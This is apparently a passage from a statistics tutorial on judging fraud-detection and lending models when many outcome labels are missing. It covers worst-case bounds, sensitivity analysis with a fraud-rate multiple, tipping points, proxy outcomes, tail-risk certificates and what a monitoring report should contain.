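Dervovic and Cashmore hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random in their six datasets, then calculated the gap between the all-right and all-wrong scores. For accuracy, the gap always equals the share of missing labels. For recall, it also depends on how rare positives are. The table shows the ranges for the bank's 10,000 payments with labels missing at random at the same three rates.

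| Labels missing | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.42 to 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.71 to 0.91 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.33 to 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.88 |

Dervovic and Cashmore call such bounds "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner" and propose multiple imputation instead. According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later played it down because he too considered the resulting errors too large to be useful.

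Manski thinks researchers should report the wide range. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Assuming data are missing at random (MAR) usually produces a single figure, but he argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. If a range is too wide to act on, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like.

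Case D supports Manski's warning about narrow answers. Multiple imputation gave a recall of 0.72 to 0.76, which excludes the true value of 0.80. The worst-case range is correct given the labels alone, but it is too cautious as a summary of all the evidence. Recall could be as low as 0.097 only if 83% of all payments were fraudulent, which nobody at the bank would believe.

Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. If the model's vendor had guaranteed a recall of 0.90, the bank could show that the model fell short, because no possible values of the missing labels would bring recall above 0.889. With 10% of labels missing at random, the bank could show that accuracy is at least 0.80 without assuming anything about the missing labels. But the bank could not tell whether recall is above 0.75 from the worst-case range in case D.

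### Sensitivity analysis with one number

A sensitivity analysis recomputes a result under a range of assumptions about the missing labels. In case D, the bank can express the assumption as one number: the fraud rate among unlabelled unflagged payments, divided by the rate among labelled ones. The labelled rate is 100 / 910, or 11%. With a multiple of k, the 7,390 unlabelled payments contain about 812 × k frauds, so

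recall = 800 / (900 + 812 × k).

| Multiple k | Frauds among unlabelled payments | Share of missed frauds that customers reported | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,624 | 6% | 0.32 |
| 1 (MAR) | 812 | 11% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 406 | 20% | 0.61 |
| 0.12 (the truth) | 100 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.89 |

Dropping the unlabelled payments gives the same recall as assuming a multiple of 0, and reweighting under MAR gives the same recall as assuming a multiple of 1. A bank that reports only one of these figures is therefore assuming a multiple of 0 or 1, even if it doesn't say so.

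Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use the same idea for loans, bail and medical tests. The researcher chooses a lowest and a highest multiple of the labelled rate, and the method applies them separately to each combination of recorded features. It gives limits for recall, false positive rate, precision, calibration and other measures. It requires overlap, because a kind of case with no labels has no labelled rate to multiply.

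#### Finding the tipping point

The tipping point is the multiple at which a decision changes. Suppose the bank retrains its model whenever recall falls below 0.75. Setting recall to 0.75 in the formula gives

k = (800 / 0.75 − 900) / 812 ≈ 0.21.

The bank should therefore keep the model if fraud is less than about 0.21 times as common among the unlabelled payments as among the labelled ones. At the tipping point there are 167 hidden frauds, so customers have reported 100 of 267 missed frauds, or 37.5%. The bank's fraud team can then consider whether at least 37.5% of victims call, which they may find easier to judge than the 0.21 ratio.

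Rambachan and colleagues find the opposite for human decisions. They prefer to assume limits on what the outcomes of refused applicants or detained defendants could have been, because it is hard to reason about how unrecorded information affected a judge or loan officer. They analysed personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated the "breakdown" level, which is how different the missing outcomes would have to be for this gap to disappear.

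### How outside knowledge limits the range

A sensitivity analysis is only useful if the bank can rule out some multiples. Just knowing which group is more likely to respond helps. If the bank is confident that victims are at least as likely to respond as other customers, it can rule out multiples above 1, which raises the lowest possible recall from 0.097 to 0.467.

An estimate of the total number of frauds helps more. Suppose figures from similar banks suggest that between 9.5% and 10.5% of such payments are fraudulent. This bank would then have 950 to 1,050 frauds in its 10,000 payments, which gives a recall of 0.76 to 0.84. The whole range is above 0.75, so the bank would keep the model. But this range is reliable only if the other banks have similar customers and their figures include unreported frauds.

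A bank that audited a random sample last year can also use the multiple from that audit if customers' reporting habits have not changed.

#### Stand-in outcomes

Rambachan and colleagues show how to use a proxy outcome to set limits on the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender knows whether each applicant defaulted on some other debt. For 85% of the applicants who received its loan, the outcome of the other debt matches the outcome of the loan. Among refused applicants, 10% defaulted on the other debt.

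If the record would also match the outcome on this loan for 85% of refused applicants, it would be wrong for 15%. At one extreme, all of the 10% who defaulted elsewhere would have repaid this loan, and another 5% would have defaulted on it. At the other extreme, the 10% would have defaulted on this loan, and so would another 15%. The refused applicants' default rate on this loan therefore lies between 5% and 25%. This range depends on the proxy being equally reliable in both groups, which the lender can't check from its own records.

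#### Comparison with a known cause

The bank can also ask what the multiple would be if it had failed to record something important. In the earlier example of an analyst who browsed unflagged payments, labels were MAR when the log included whether the addresses matched. Without that column, the fraud rate was 9.2% among labelled payments and 1.9% among unlabelled ones, a multiple of 0.20. If the bank suspects that an unrecorded reason influenced the analyst as strongly as the addresses did, its range of multiples should extend at least that far from 1.

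*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) describes a formal version of this comparison. The analyst leaves out one recorded feature at a time and measures how much the predicted outcomes and the selection weights change, and how closely the two changes are related. The analyst can then judge whether an unrecorded cause is likely to be stronger than, for example, age or income. The results can guide this judgement, but they don't set an upper limit on the strength of an unrecorded cause, which may matter more than any recorded feature.

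### Limits on the worst errors

A model can have a good average score and still make very large errors on a few cases. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives bounds on "tail risk", the average error among, say, the worst 5% of predictions. Missing labels matter a great deal for this measure because the largest errors may be on unlabelled cases.

Mansouri's method rests on four assumptions:

- The outcome is yes or no.
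- The error on any one case has a fixed maximum.
- Every kind of case has at least some minimum chance of being labelled.
- Among cases with the same features, the odds of a positive outcome differ between labelled and unlabelled cases by at most a factor of Γ (gamma), which the analyst chooses from outside knowledge.

If these conditions hold, the method gives the exact range of tail risks consistent with the data. A wider range, called a "certificate", allows for chance and for errors in the models used to estimate the exact range. In simulations with Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the certificate's average width from 0.614 to 0.147. The exact range was 0.095 wide throughout.

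Mansouri also hid known outcomes of LendingClub loans, leaving about 45% of labels visible. The hiding process had a true Γ of 3. With Γ set to 3, the method ranked pairs of models by tail risk correctly in 37 of 60 comparisons and left 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, which assumes MAR, it ranked every pair in 120 comparisons across two definitions of the tail and got 16 wrong.

If Γ is set too low, the range can exclude the true value. Before they were widened to allow for chance, the estimated ranges never contained the true tail risk when Γ was below 2. The bank would have the same problem if it put this kind of limit on recall. In case D, the odds of fraud are nine times higher among labelled unflagged payments than among unlabelled ones. If the bank chose Γ = 3, it would report a recall of 0.28 to 0.67, which excludes the true 0.80.

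The third assumption can easily fail. In a separate analysis of 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, nearly half had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub issued no loans in that group. For those applicants, Mansouri had to extrapolate from a model fitted to issued loans, so the resulting ranges are estimates and the method's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Comparing models on accuracy and fairness

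A bank can sometimes show that one model is more accurate than another even if it can't determine the accuracy of either. Suppose two models assess 1,000 loan applicants and 400 have no label, so the worst-case range for each model's accuracy is 40 percentage points wide. The models disagree on only 100 applicants, 80 of whom have labels. The new model is correct for 60 of those 80 and the old one for 20. Even if the old model was correct for all 20 unlabelled applicants in dispute, it would have 40 correct answers to the new model's 60. The other 380 missing labels don't affect the comparison, because both models made the same prediction for those applicants.

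*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses similar reasoning to study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The "frontier" is the set of algorithms that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. The paper measures accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups, such as men and women, and fairness by how similar the groups' rates of favourable decisions are. Missing labels affect only the error rates, because the lender knows its own decisions.

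To test an existing algorithm, they fill in every missing label with the algorithm's own decision, which is the most favourable case for it. If another algorithm still beats it, the existing one cannot be on the frontier, whatever the missing labels are. They then construct a single replacement that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, for every possible set of values of the missing labels.

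The method makes no assumption about why labels are missing, but the outcome must be yes or no, and these particular measures of accuracy and fairness must be the relevant ones. Every combination of features must also include labelled cases with each outcome and members of both groups. Software that refuses everyone below a threshold breaks this condition. Liu, Molinari and Velez can locate the frontier exactly only if labels are missing at random and there is overlap. Their October 2026 draft contains the theory, and they are still developing the software and applications.

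### Giving probabilities to the assumptions

An analyst who reports only a range treats every multiple inside it as equally acceptable. Bayesian sensitivity analysis lets the analyst say that some are more likely than others. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) explains how to do this in studies of medical treatments. The analyst models the chance that an outcome is missing as depending on the outcome itself, then either fixes the strength of that dependence at a series of values or gives it a probability distribution.

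In one simulated example, 1,000 patients received one of two treatments, but the outcome was known for only 74. Under MAR, the estimated difference in remission rates was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9 to 41. The analysis then assumed that, among patients who received the first treatment, those who went into remission were more likely to have a missing outcome. Once their odds of a missing outcome were about twice those of the others on that treatment, the interval no longer included zero. Oganisian recommends showing the results for the whole series of assumed odds ratios, because readers may disagree about whether a factor of two is small.

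The method assumes that the formula for missingness is right and that the chosen probabilities are reasonable. In this example, it also assumes that treatment was as good as random among patients with the same recorded features.

The data may not correct the analyst's beliefs. Suppose one analyst thinks the bank's multiple is equally likely to be anything from 0.05 to 0.25, and another thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. Ignoring chance variation in the counts, the first would report a 95% interval for recall of 0.73 to 0.85, and the second 0.43 to 0.51. Both beliefs fit case D perfectly, so anyone who reports such an interval should also report the beliefs behind it.

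### What a monitoring report should contain

A reader who sees only a recall of 0.889 cannot tell that about three quarters of the payments have no label. The table shows what the bank could report instead for case D, using the outside estimate of 950 to 1,050 frauds.

| Item | Entry for case D |
|---|---|
| Label coverage by score band | Score 0.47 (flagged): 1,700 of 1,700. Score 0.024 (unflagged): 910 of 8,300 |
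| Label coverage over time | Labels for unflagged payments three months after the month ended: 100 frauds and 810 legitimate, beside the same counts for earlier months |
| Source of labels | Analysts for flagged payments, customers for the rest |
| Assumed mechanism | MNAR: victims respond more often than other customers |
| Recall on labelled payments only | 0.889 |
| Recall with no assumptions | 0.097 to 0.889 |
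| Recall if 9.5% to 10.5% of payments are fraudulent | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Tipping point | Recall is below 0.75 if customers report fewer than 37.5% of missed frauds |

Most models have more than two scores, so the report would need more bands. Low coverage in the bottom band is a particular concern, because a new scam that the model does not recognise will probably get a low score.

Reports of coverage over time should include the number of labels of each kind. The earlier false alarm occurred because customers went from reporting 50% of missed frauds to reporting 90%. That change would raise coverage of unflagged payments only from 11.0% to 11.9%, but it would raise the number of reported frauds from 100 to 180.

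Some operators may also need this information for regulators. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation and an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may be wrong.

The bank should choose its range of assumptions before it calculates recall, because otherwise it could keep adjusting the range until the model passes. Mansouri notes that if the bank chooses the limit from the data, or draws conclusions at several limits, its statistical margins have to account for that.
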